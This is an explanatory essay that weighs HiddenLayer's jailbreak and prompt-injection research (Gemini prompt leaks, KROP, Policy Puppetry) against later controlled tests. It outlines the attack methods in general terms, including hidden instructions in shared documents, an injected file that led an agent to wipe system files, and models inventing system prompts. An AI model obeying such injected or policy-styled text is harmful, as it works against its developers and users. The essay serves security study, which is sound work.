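# Kenneth Yeung and HiddenLayer on the fragility of AI safety training: the claims and the evidence

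## What HiddenLayer claims, and how safety training works

Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making weapons. Security researchers call a prompt that gets past this training a jailbreak. Kenneth Yeung looks for such prompts at HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells security products for AI. Between March 2024 and April 2025, he and his colleagues published three write-ups of attacks. One dealt with Google's Gemini models. Another introduced Knowledge Return Oriented Prompting (KROP), which hides an instruction behind references that the model can work out. The last introduced Policy Puppetry, which makes a user's request look like a file of rules. HiddenLayer drew conclusions from this attack about the whole industry's training methods.

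McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* that a single prompt can be "designed to work across all of the major frontier ...". They pointed to "the inherent flaws in solely relying on RLHF", or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the answers that people rate higher. They also wrote that LLMs are "incapable of truly self-monitoring for dangerous content", so their users need additional security tools, and gave HiddenLayer's own platform as an example.

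### Yeung's voice and the company's

Yeung was an associate threat researcher in 2024 and is now a senior AI security researcher, according to HiddenLayer's *Advancing the Science of AI Security*. His speaker biography for a 2025 conference of OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, lists him as a "top finisher" in two contests, HackAPrompt 2023 and Dreadnode's Man vs Machine, but doesn't give his placings. HackAPrompt entrants competed to trick language models into disobeying their instructions, so his record is at least relevant to testing safety training.

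Yeung's share of the argument varies between write-ups. He wrote the KROP paper with one co-author and Policy Puppetry with three. The Gemini post, HiddenLayer's *New Google Gemini Vulnerability Enabling Profound Misuse* (2024), has no byline, but Dark Reading treated the work as his and quoted him throughout *Google's Gemini AI Vulnerable to Content Manipulation* to explain it. He told the magazine that the weaknesses were present in most LLMs and that the risks "can be mitigated with proper awareness and security measures". Martin and Yeung (2024) took a similar tone in *Knowledge Return Oriented Prompting (KROP)*, where they credited existing defences with a "greatly reduced risk of injection" but added that these defences "aren't foolproof".

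HiddenLayer's executives made stronger claims in Forbes' *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM’s Safeguards* (2025). Chris Sestito, its co-founder and chief executive, said that more bypasses would keep surfacing, which made it "critical for enterprises and governments to adopt dedicated AI security solutions". Jason Martin, the director of adversarial research and a co-author of both KROP and Policy Puppetry, said that the vulnerability was "rooted deep in the model's training data" and harder to fix than a flaw in code. Malcolm Harkins, the chief trust and security officer, warned of healthcare chatbots that give improper medical advice or expose patients' data. Yeung does not appear in the article, and its heading "RLHF Is Not a Silver Bullet" is Forbes' own phrase. In a more recent notice for a podcast, HiddenLayer advertised Sestito's account of why a jailbreak it had published two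 years earlier "still works on every major model" and why guardrails should not come from the company that builds the model. The notice does not identify the jailbreak or any test.

A single remark from 2024 is not enough to show that Yeung is more moderate than the rest of HiddenLayer. The remark is compatible with the company's sales pitch, because a HiddenLayer product is itself a "security measure". In *Doors of AIpportunity*, a talk abstract, Schulz and Yeung (2025) promised listeners that they would learn to "make any LLM say whatever they want". Writing alone a year later in *Inside the Prompt*, Yeung (2026) asked for "layered controls outside the model itself" where security is at stake. This is close to the company's position on outside tools, but narrower than the claim that models cannot monitor themselves at all.

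HiddenLayer has an obvious commercial interest in that verdict. The company was founded in 2022 and sells a platform that, according to SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, finds the AI systems a firm uses, checks where their components come from, simulates attacks on them and protects them while they run. The September 2026 funding round brought the total it has raised to over $155 million. HiddenLayer says its research team's findings go into the platform. But it also has a commercial interest in good relations with AI developers. HiddenLayer (2026) lists an unnamed "leading frontier model provider" among its customers and Microsoft's venture fund among its investors, and Microsoft's Copilot was one of the products that Policy Puppetry defeated. These interests don't make the claims false, but they are a reason to want evidence from people who don't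 sell AI security products.

### How RLHF teaches a refusal

A language model that has completed only its first stage of training just continues text. When Yeung greeted one of Meta's small Llama models in that state, it continued his text as if completing a document instead of greeting him back. Developers turn such a model into an assistant with further training, such as RLHF, which in its standard form has four steps. The harmless example used here is a user who asks for a forged doctor's note to get out of a day's work.

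First, people write example answers to a large set of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. For the forged note, the example might be a polite refusal with an offer to help write an honest request for leave.

Next, the model produces several answers to each request, and human raters compare them. Suppose answer A supplies the note, while answer B declines and offers the honest letter. Under the developer's guidelines, raters should prefer B, and most do.

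The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

If the reward model scores B at 2 and A at 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers B is about 82 per cent. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded comparisons as well as possible.

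Last comes optimisation. The assistant answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm alters the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In outline it maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the model before this step)

where β is a number that the developer chooses. The second term keeps the assistant from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. After enough rounds, a request for a forged note makes a polite refusal much more probable than a note.

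This procedure produces a tendency, because no one writes down a rule against forged documents that a program could check. The formula averages over the requests the developer used in training, so a request unlike any of them contributes nothing to the average. The reward model has the same limit, since it learned from a finite set of comparisons and can only extrapolate to unfamiliar kinds of text. In practice, models extrapolate rather well. One that has learned to refuse a request for the forged note in plain English will usually refuse it in French or with the sentences reordered, and the training would be nearly useless without that ability. But two assistants could score equally well on every training request and still respond differently when the same request comes in an unfamiliar format.

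In its first write-up, HiddenLayer argued that developers cannot fine-tune a model on every attack that exists, so rewording a request can get around the training. Gemini denied having a system prompt when the testers asked for it by name, but disclosed its instructions when they used a synonym. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI security researcher, gave a related account in AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024). He said that safety training is "not unlearning", and that the model keeps what it knows but learns not to voice it in certain circumstances. Ladish was discussing how easily further training can undo a refusal, which is a different attack from a clever prompt, and he admitted to having no good mechanistic understanding of why it happens. The two accounts fit together, because if the model still has the knowledge, a prompt only has to fall outside the circumstances in which the model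 learned to withhold it.

This is a reason to expect gaps, but it does not show how large they are in a given model, or why one prompt should work on the products of eight companies at once. The same reasoning applies to any system that learns from examples, including many of the filters that security companies sell. HiddenLayer's claim also includes the word "solely". Read literally, it criticizes a practice that at least one of the vendors did not follow, since Yeung himself told Dark Reading that Gemini came with "multiple layers of screening". The more interesting reading is that RLHF is the part that fails, but nobody can establish that just by sending prompts to a finished product and reading the replies.

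### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the instruction hierarchy

Most products involve a developer as well as a user and a model. The developer builds an application on someone else's model and gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user types anything. For example, the developer might tell the model that it works for an airline and should discuss only flights.

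This gives attackers a second target besides the safety training. A jailbreak gets the model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. A prompt injection makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's, and the attacker doesn't have to take part in the conversation. In the Gemini write-up, HiddenLayer's testers planted instructions in a shared document, and when a user asked the assistant about the document, it recited a poem the testers had chosen. The poem broke no safety rule, so this was a prompt injection but not a jailbreak. Conversely, someone who talks a model with no system prompt into giving forbidden advice has jailbroken it without overriding anyone else's instructions.

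HiddenLayer's writers often blur this distinction. Martin and Yeung define prompt injection as embedding additional instructions that alter a model's behaviour, and they count generating harmful content among its uses, so their definition covers most jailbreaks. This breadth is partly justified because one technique can serve both purposes. McCauley and colleagues used Policy Puppetry both to extract harmful content and to override the system prompt of a test chatbot. But the two attacks require different defences, and success with one is weak evidence about the other.

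The main defence inside the model against prompt injection is the instruction hierarchy, training that teaches a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above any text from documents or tools. Yeung explains that special markers divide the model's input into roles, such as system, user and assistant. The model's developer then trains it on conversations in which a user tries to get round the system prompt, each paired with a reply that refuses or keeps to the original instructions. In Yeung's example, a system prompt forbids any talk of a fictional bank, and the user asks about the bank. The model answers unless this training has taught it to decline. Similar examples, with the hostile instruction placed in a document, train the model not to follow such instructions.

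The hierarchy is therefore another behaviour learned from examples, with the same weakness as the others. Yeung writes that such mechanisms "do not create hard security boundaries in the traditional sense". Research from outside HiddenLayer supports him. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a 2026 paper, used probes, which detect what a model's internal activity represents, to measure which role a model internally assigns to text. Text that imitated the style of a trusted role was represented much like text that really had that role, whatever its label. Before the model produced any output, the degree of confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed. In a plain-language account of the paper, the researchers call roles "an attempted type system for language", meaning labels that should determine how the model treats a piece of text, as types in a programming language keep numbers apart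 from words.

This background helps explain why McCauley and colleagues called Policy Puppetry "the first post-instruction hierarchy alignment bypass" to work against almost all frontier models, a phrase they did not define. OpenAI researchers had published the instruction hierarchy as a training method a year earlier, in April 2024. A model that has learned the ranking should give a rule file typed by a user no more authority than any other user message. According to HiddenLayer, Policy Puppetry got models from different vendors to give such a file more authority, which no earlier attack had done across vendors since the new training was introduced.

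The claim is hard to check because HiddenLayer did not say which of the models on its list had received hierarchy training, or compare its technique with earlier attacks on the same models. The phrase also fits only half of the result. A hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions of different rank, so it applies directly to the test chatbot whose developer had forbidden medical advice. When a user asks for something dangerous and the developer has given no instruction about it, the refusal has to come from the rest of the safety training.

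### "Universal" and "transferable"

McCauley and colleagues wrote that their bypass was both universal and transferable, whereas earlier bypasses were not universal and almost never transferable. They defined a universal bypass as one that can "extract any kind of harmful content from a particular model", and a transferable bypass as one that can "extract particular harmful content from any model".

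Universality and transferability are independent. In a test of three models on ten kinds of forbidden request, a prompt that gets all ten answers from one model and none from the other two is universal for that model but does not transfer. A prompt that gets a forged doctor's note from all three models but fails on the other nine requests transfers without being universal. The universal prompt is worse for a vendor because it gets answers to every kind of request the model was trained to refuse. The transferable prompt is more useful to an attacker who does not know which model an application uses.

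Policy Puppetry is a template with a slot for the request. HiddenLayer calls it universal because an attacker can fill the slot with one request after another, and transferable because the filled-in prompt can be used unchanged on different models. HiddenLayer is inconsistent about the second claim. The post's summary describes one prompt for all major models, but further down HiddenLayer writes that the prompt works on "almost all models without any modifications" and that three models built to reason at length before answering (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5) needed small changes to the request. More accurately, one template worked on every model on the list, and one unchanged prompt worked on most of them.

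The definitions set no minimum for how many kinds of request a universal prompt must cover or how often it must succeed. A prompt that worked once in twenty tries on each of ten models could count as transferable, just like one that never failed.

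## What HiddenLayer's demonstrations show, and how readers received them

None of HiddenLayer's three write-ups gives a success rate. They consist of examples showing a request and the model's reply, sometimes next to a plainer version of the request that the model refused. One example is enough to prove that a model can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often the model fails, which HiddenLayer's larger claims depend on.

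### Gemini, March 2024

HiddenLayer did most of its testing on Gemini Pro, the middle of three sizes, partly in a Google tool for developers where the testers could write the system prompt. They left the randomness settings at their defaults, gave the model a secret passphrase and told it never to reveal the phrase. This was a sensible design because the testers knew exactly what a real leak would contain.

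HiddenLayer got Gemini to reveal the passphrase in two ways. The first was the rewording already described. The second was to send a run of repeated, unusual tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads), which led Gemini to restate its instructions. HiddenLayer reported that this happened "every time" but did not say how many times it tried.

Gemini's reply revealing the passphrase listed a dozen rules, but only the one about the passphrase came from the system prompt. Gemini had made up the rest, including one about obeying the law. If the testers had not planted the passphrase, they could not have told the real rule from the invented ones.

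HiddenLayer could reach Gemini Ultra, the largest model, only through Gemini Advanced, the paid consumer product, where it had no control over the system prompt. It wrote that it was therefore unable to test the leakage and reset attacks on Ultra, but two sentences later reported extracting "segments of the system prompt" from the same model. It had no original prompt to compare them with. HiddenLayer also described the work as a test of all three sizes but gave no results for the smallest, Nano.

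The election result is minor. Gemini Pro refused to write an article about the 2024 US presidential race between two invented candidates, a caveman and a cartoon minion, but wrote it once the testers presented the task as fiction. It had already offered to write a fictional story when it refused, and it labeled the article as fiction at the end, though the testers noted that anyone could delete the label. After several turns of storytelling, Ultra produced a guide to hotwiring a car, which would be more useful to a wrongdoer. The testers had Ultra fact-check the method but did not report checking it themselves.

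HiddenLayer took the Ultra results as further evidence of "inverse scaling", the tendency of larger models to do worse at some tasks. Showing this would require running the same attacks on Ultra and Pro and comparing the failure rates. HiddenLayer could not run some of the attacks on Ultra, and it did not report trying the car request on Pro.

The shared-document test is the most worrying because the victim does nothing wrong. Instructions hidden in a Google document made the assistant ask the user for a password before it recited the poem. HiddenLayer argued that a real attacker could have the password sent elsewhere, but did not demonstrate that step. Google had removed a similar feature from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, because of the risk of malicious files, then restored it in Gemini Advanced. A company spokesperson said in SC Media's *Google Gemini bugs enable prompt leaks injection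 via Workspace plugin* that an attacker could make the attack more likely to succeed by titling the document to match the victim's work, for example as a travel itinerary.

In its response to SC Media, Google did not dispute what the testers saw. It said that it regularly attacks its own models to find weaknesses and trains them against such prompts, that it had no evidence of anyone using these flaws to harm Gemini users, and that such flaws are not uncommon across the industry. Its spokesperson also said that the election article was fictional and that Google was already restricting election questions. When HiddenLayer later used hidden instructions to make Gemini for Workspace display a phishing message, Google called the behaviour intended, according to OODA Loop's *AI Security Firm Shows How Threat Actors Could Abuse Google Gemini*.

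Yeung told Dark Reading that a leaked system prompt could help an attacker do anything from making the model talk nonsense to opening a remote shell, which would let the attacker run commands directly on the developer's computers. HiddenLayer demonstrated nothing close to a remote shell in its tests.

### KROP, June 2024

KROP takes its name from return-oriented programming, a hacking technique that assembles an attack from pieces of code already present in the target. Martin and Yeung assembled their attacks from references to material the model had learned in training.

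Their first serious case was DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, which users reached through ChatGPT. GPT-4o, the model running the chat, refused a plain request for a picture of a famous cartoon mouse smoking, but produced it when the testers described both the character and the habit indirectly. Comparing the two requests shows that the indirect wording made a difference. However, the forbidden content was mild, and a model might be less likely to refuse it than to refuse instructions for a weapon.

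The database case matters more in practice. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, came with an example program that turns a user's question into a database command and runs it. As supplied, the program would delete a table of employee records if a user told it to, because its system prompt didn't forbid this. Martin and Yeung added a line forbidding that command, and the model then refused the direct request. An indirect request still got the model to write the command, and the program deleted the table. A variant that replaced part of the text with an image also got GPT-4o to write the command.

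This failure had a real effect, although the defence that failed was only one sentence in a system prompt. It shows that developers should not rely on such a sentence to protect a database.

The paper offers much less evidence for its claim about filters. Martin and Yeung wrote that KROP makes injections "virtually undetectable" to most security measures, and that a disguised instruction is "indistinguishable to a prompt filter", but they did not run a named prompt filter on any of their examples. The claim is plausible for a filter that looks for suspicious words, because the words are absent. A filter that uses a language model to interpret prompts might understand the allusions as well as the target model does, but that would have to be tested. HiddenLayer's blog version, *Boosting Security for AI*, made the even broader claim that existing defences "cannot effectively stop attacks".

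The paper also does not report how many attempts the team made. Its acknowledgements thank a colleague for improving the image example, so the printed prompt was probably not the first one the team wrote. Martin and Yeung credited earlier work, comparing one variant to WordGame, an obfuscation method that other researchers had published a month before.

### Policy Puppetry, April 2025

McCauley and colleagues combined the rule-file format with a fictional scene and encoded text in their universal prompt. McCauley told Forbes that the team first found a prompt that worked well on ChatGPT 4o and then discovered "to our surprise" that it worked on practically all other models. If that account is right, it is the project's best evidence that the attack transfers between models, because the team had not tuned the prompt to the others.

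The results fill a table of 21 models from eight vendors, which breaks down as follows.

| Vendor | Models | "Yes" | "Yes (with minor adjustments)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Google | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral AI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 18 | 3 |

McCauley and colleagues read the three adjusted entries as a sign that advanced reasoning models are slightly more resilient, but DeepSeek R1 is also a reasoning model and has a plain "Yes". Calling the adjustments "minor" is also doubtful, since the team described the requests it used on Gemini 2.5 and o1 as "quite a bit more complex" in the same post. The team claims that attackers now have a "point-and-shoot approach" that works even when they don't know which model they face. But because some models needed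 adjusted requests, such an attacker might have to try several versions.

A "Yes" is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The published table is consistent with either a strong or a weak attack, depending on how many times the team tried the prompt on each model. If they tried it once on each of the 18 models marked "Yes", the attack must be strong, because a prompt that works 80 per cent of the time would succeed on all 18 in only about 2 per cent of such tests. If they tried it 50 times on each model and counted any success, a prompt that works 10 per cent of the time would produce the same 18 entries about 91 per cent of the time. McCauley and colleagues wrote that encoding the request gave "more consistent results" on advanced models and for the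 worst requests, so the prompt evidently failed some of the time.

They also did not explain how they judged whether a reply was harmful. Graders can disagree about a reply that adopts the requested tone but leaves out the crucial steps. By contrast, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a later test of newer models, counted every attempt and recorded a jailbreak only when at least four of five judges ruled the reply harmful.

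The team also did not report whether the answers were correct. A model that has stopped refusing can still get the chemistry wrong, and it may invent details when writing a fictional scene. HiddenLayer had good reason not to publish working instructions for a weapon, but it could have asked a specialist to rate the replies for accuracy and published only the ratings.

The post includes screenshots of harmful replies from seven of the 21 models, with none from Meta, Mistral or Qwen. Its four sample requests concern a biological agent, uranium, a bomb and an illegal drug. That is narrow evidence for the claim of "practically any form of harmful content", and none of the four is about self-harm, which the team lists among the content it extracted. The table does not specify whether the team reached each model through a consumer app or an API, and the two may have different filters and system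 prompts.

The demonstration on a test chatbot is easier to assess because the expected reply was known in advance. The team told a healthcare assistant to answer every request for medical advice with one fixed sentence, but Policy Puppetry got it to write a treatment plan, so the system prompt clearly failed. The team used no fictional scene or encoded text here, so the attack depended more on the rule-file format than it did in the weapons prompts.

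### The press and readers' own attempts

Three outlets that covered Policy Puppetry added little to HiddenLayer's account. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* noted that researchers had jailbroken models by other methods before, but repeated as fact the claim that models cannot truly monitor themselves. Tangermann's *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*, on the news site Futurism, quoted part of a ChatGPT reply in which the speaker promises a "legal" and "ethical" way to enrich uranium, but the excerpt doesn't show whether anything dangerous followed. The Forbes article quotes only HiddenLayer employees. None of the three reported running the prompt or included a vendor's response, although Google had answered reporters about the Gemini findings a year earlier.

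Few named safety researchers have assessed the demonstrations, and none of these articles quotes one from outside HiddenLayer. The liveliest scrutiny came from mostly pseudonymous programmers on the discussion site Hacker News, in a thread called *The Policy Puppetry Prompt*.

Readers who tried the prompt reported mixed results. One tested it on DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and on several models running locally, and said it didn't work: "Either they are lying or this is already patched." Another couldn't get it to work on Copilot. A third tried several variants on Claude and received a creative refusal each time. A fourth said the attack "absolutely works" on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had also worked on DeepSeek V3. This reader reached both models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

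These reports of failures are evidence against the idea that anyone can paste in the prompt and get a result, but they can't refute HiddenLayer's table. A few failures are compatible with a prompt that works half the time, and a vendor could have blocked the published wording within hours. HiddenLayer acknowledged in a webinar that companies running their own models could block specific attacks.

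The reported successes are also doubtful. The fourth reader was trying to extract system prompts and noticed that Claude's came out slightly different each time. The version the reader posted gave the date as January 2024, more than a year before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer who reaches a model through such a service normally supplies the system prompt, so there may have been nothing to leak. The most likely explanation is that Claude invented a plausible system prompt to suit the scene, much as Gemini had padded out its real one. McCauley and colleagues published screenshots of system prompts from ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.7 without comparing them with the originals, so those may be invented too.

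### Is it new, and is it harmful?

One Hacker News commenter dismissed the technique as "just a variant of the classic" request to play a character, which had been around for more than four years. HiddenLayer partly concedes this in its own post, which calls role-play "well-known". In a webinar on 8 May 2025, its researchers replied that neither role-play nor encoding is essential. According to an attendee's notes, *Policy Puppetry* (2025), they said role-play had sped up the search for a universal prompt and encoding had helped the prompt transfer to more models.

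The healthcare chatbot supports part of that reply, because the rule-file format overrode its system prompt without a fictional scene. For weapons and other dangerous requests, HiddenLayer published no comparison of the format alone, the role-play alone and the two together, so the commenter could be right that the old role-play trick was mainly responsible for getting past safety training.

Other readers doubted that the outputs matter at all. "Safety and unsafety are not attributes of information," wrote a commenter called eadmund, who considered a model that explains bomb-making no more dangerous than a library book on the subject. Another complained of an overcautious chatbot that had refused to translate a coarse but ordinary sentence. The library comparison is strong where the information is easy to find, but weaker where a model can answer follow-up questions and correct a novice's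 mistakes. One commenter asked what would happen if models made such crimes so easy that the police could not keep up. This argument depends heavily on the accuracy of the answers, which HiddenLayer did not measure.

A commenter called eximius defended the tests on different grounds, asking why anyone should trust a developer to stop a model from "executing a harmful action" if the developer can't stop it from saying something. On this view, asking for the forbidden recipe is an easy way to test whether training can control behaviour at all. Others answered that the way to prevent a harmful action is to restrict what the software around the model may do.

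HiddenLayer's own defence is similar to that of eximius. Its speakers listed "just a jailbreak" among the misconceptions about their work and said they had first built the technique to attack agents, which are systems where a model can use tools as well as talk. Their example was a tax adviser that they tried to make explain how to avoid tax completely, but that attack could still only produce bad advice. A recorded demonstration with a version of Claude that could operate a computer was a better example, because the harm went beyond providing information. A user asked Claude to summarise a file containing a Policy Puppetry attack, and Claude ran a command that wiped the machine's system files.

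The recording shows one run, and the notes give no failure rate. HiddenLayer's companion post for business readers warns of possible factory shutdowns and faulty aircraft maintenance, but it describes no test of either.

An exchange at the end of the webinar helps explain the readers' mixed results. An attendee had found that GPT-4o could resist the attack when the prompt did not target specific parts of the system prompt. Martin replied that refusals are useful to the attacker, who adds each one to the list of forbidden replies and tries again. He said HiddenLayer generally had no trouble getting past GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 this way. This is a credible account of how a skilled tester works, but it also means that the attack relies on repeated adjustment, so the number of attempts is one of the most important things to report.

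Another attendee asked whether criminals were already using the technique. Harkins believed they were, but said companies lacked the tools to detect it, so he had no cases to offer.

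## Controlled tests: does one prompt still defeat every vendor, and is RLHF to blame?

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the kind of count that HiddenLayer's table lacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke publicly known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, including role-play, text encodings and the imitation of policies, which can be combined into more than 100 million prompts. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500 by hand. The team mostly adapted published techniques instead of copying them, because vendors block prompts that circulate widely. They therefore tested the type of attack that HiddenLayer described, not its exact wording.

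The 360 harmful requests cover five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), with 72 in each. Half ask for dangerous technical detail without giving a purpose, and half make the harmful purpose plain. Timm and colleagues first tested each combination on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it passed that screen too, on all 72. They called a combination universal for a model if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one domain. The early screens saved money and probably rejected few universal combinations. A combination with a true success rate of 75 per cent would fail the eight-request screen less than 3 per cent of the time, if its successes are independent.

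A reply counted as a successful attack only if three automated graders agreed that it complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the expected harmful content. Checked against human labels on 600 replies, the graders passed 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks and missed 23.6 per cent of the successful ones. The success counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-made | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
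|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. Three of FAR.AI's four vendors (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) appear in HiddenLayer's 2025 table, where every model failed. By July 2026, only Google's model of the three still fell to fixed prompts of this kind. This is good evidence against the claim that one prompt still defeats every major vendor.

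HiddenLayer's description still fits the two weaker models. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal on Grok 4.5, although the expert had not tuned them to any one model. DeepSeek did even worse in an earlier FAR.AI test, *Security Stress Test* (2026), where attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every domain. One of those attacks was a public jailbreak written for the previous model, and it worked unchanged.

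FAR.AI's threshold is also easier to meet than HiddenLayer's definition of universal, which covers any kind of harmful content. FAR.AI would count a combination that worked only on cyber requests. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), obscures this difference by stating that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. But the technical report lists zero biological universal jailbreaks among the expert's combinations for that model, down from ten for Grok 4.3.

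### What a score of zero leaves open

At 95 per cent confidence, zero successes in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. Among more than 100 million combinations, that could still mean about 300,000 working prompts. The expert's 500 failures make such a large number less likely but don't rule it out.

The more serious limit is that Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks. They excluded methods that revise the prompt based on the target's responses, because running such a search for every request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can work especially well on the most robust models. The $14,000 figure is therefore a lower bound only for someone using FAR.AI's tools and random search, and a skilled attacker using other methods might pay much less.

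Cisco, which also sells security products, found in *Proprietary Problems* that persistence can make attacks more successful. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19 per cent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74 per cent on GPT-5.4. With repeated attempts over several turns, the rates rose to 11.16 and 24.68 per cent. Three Amazon models, however, resisted the longer attacks better than the single-message ones.

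FAR.AI's ranking may already be out of date, because vendors can catch up quickly. F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) had similar results in August, with Claude Fable 5 at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. But the newer Grok 4.7 High is third in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. F5 sells security products too, though it rates some vendors' own safeguards highly.

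Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public contests in breaking them, has figures for the models of November 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that one attempt gets help with biological weapons at 2.9 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. In a contest that month, the rate of successful attempts ranged from 0.3 per cent on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. By the formula given earlier, even a 0.3 per cent success rate gives an attacker about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts. But each success of this kind gets only one forbidden answer, which is far less than a universal jailbreak would give.

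### One prompt for every model, or a prompt for each

HiddenLayer claims that one prompt defeats every model, which means an attacker can write a single text and use it anywhere. This is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that every model has some prompt that defeats it. In that case, each model might need a different prompt, which might take days of expert work to find.

The closest repeat of HiddenLayer's experiment supports only part of the stronger claim. In 2026 a researcher working in a personal capacity ran the same template on 23 models from seven companies. The test used 179 forbidden requests and counted only replies that an automated judge gave a perfect score. The template succeeded almost every time on DeepSeek's models and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and every time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. HiddenLayer's 2025 report that its prompt worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks more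 credible. But the template never succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5, which shows that a vendor can fix this kind of weakness.

The template also worked for different reasons on different models, so a prompt that defeats two models doesn't necessarily exploit the same flaw in both. Removing one of the template's components cut the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

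The weaker claim has better support. Xander Davies works on jailbreaks at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with the cooperation of several leading developers. He told an audience in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. He used "universal jailbreak" to mean a method that consistently gets accurate harmful information over many exchanges, which is a demanding standard.

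The effort involved has risen sharply. Davies compared two models released six months apart. The older one took his team about ten minutes, using a public attack they already knew, while the newer one took over seven hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put the difference in expert effort at 40 times and again reported vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested.

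Davies called the time a jailbreak takes a rough measure, and that time depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. On one model, biological misuse took about five hours to unlock and other harmful categories about ten minutes. Developers have concentrated their defences on a few catastrophic risks, and FAR.AI tested mostly those. A vendor that scores zero on those risks may still be easy to jailbreak on subjects such as self-harm, which HiddenLayer also listed.

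The institute's more recent results support the same conclusion. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response* reports that it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours of testing. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed combinations was universal on that model. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the institute's experts look for new attacks and can adjust them as they go. Amazon researchers also found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

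### Why such prompts work

HiddenLayer attributed Policy Puppetry's success to the way developers train models on instructions and policies. It did not test this explanation, which it could have done, for example, by giving the same instructions in a different style. The explanation is plausible, since a model trained on many rule files might learn to obey anything that looks like one.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* includes a roughly similar test of a different attack. The researchers wrote text that resembled a model's private reasoning and placed it in a user message. Across 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models, the attack succeeded about 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with at most 4 per cent for plain requests or standard jailbreaks. The rate was above 80 per cent for three models and between 17 and 52 per cent for the GPT-5 family.

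Next they had another model reword the false reasoning to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style. The success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. Yet absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones, 60 per cent of the time compared with 63. This would be hard to explain if the models were being persuaded by the argument. The researchers think a model mistakes text in the style of its own reasoning for its own conclusion, and so doesn't examine it.

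Their measurements of the model's internal activity fit this account. The researchers trained a probe on neutral web text placed under different role labels, so that it could learn only the labels' effect inside the model. When they applied the probe to real attacks, it gave the false reasoning an average 79 per cent probability of being the model's own, compared with 68 per cent for the model's real reasoning. For the reworded version, the figure was 29 per cent.

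This gives HiddenLayer's observation a possible mechanism. A file of rules typed by a user might gain authority because it sounds like text from a developer. However, the researchers did not test prompts that imitate policies, and one of their results makes this explanation less certain. Position affected how models recognised a system prompt more than labels did, and the later a piece of text came in the input, the less the model represented it as system text. A rule file in a user's message comes after the real system prompt, so its style would have to outweigh its later position. The results also leave open why one prompt should work across vendors, because all six attacked models came from OpenAI and the probes ran on four open models of moderate size.

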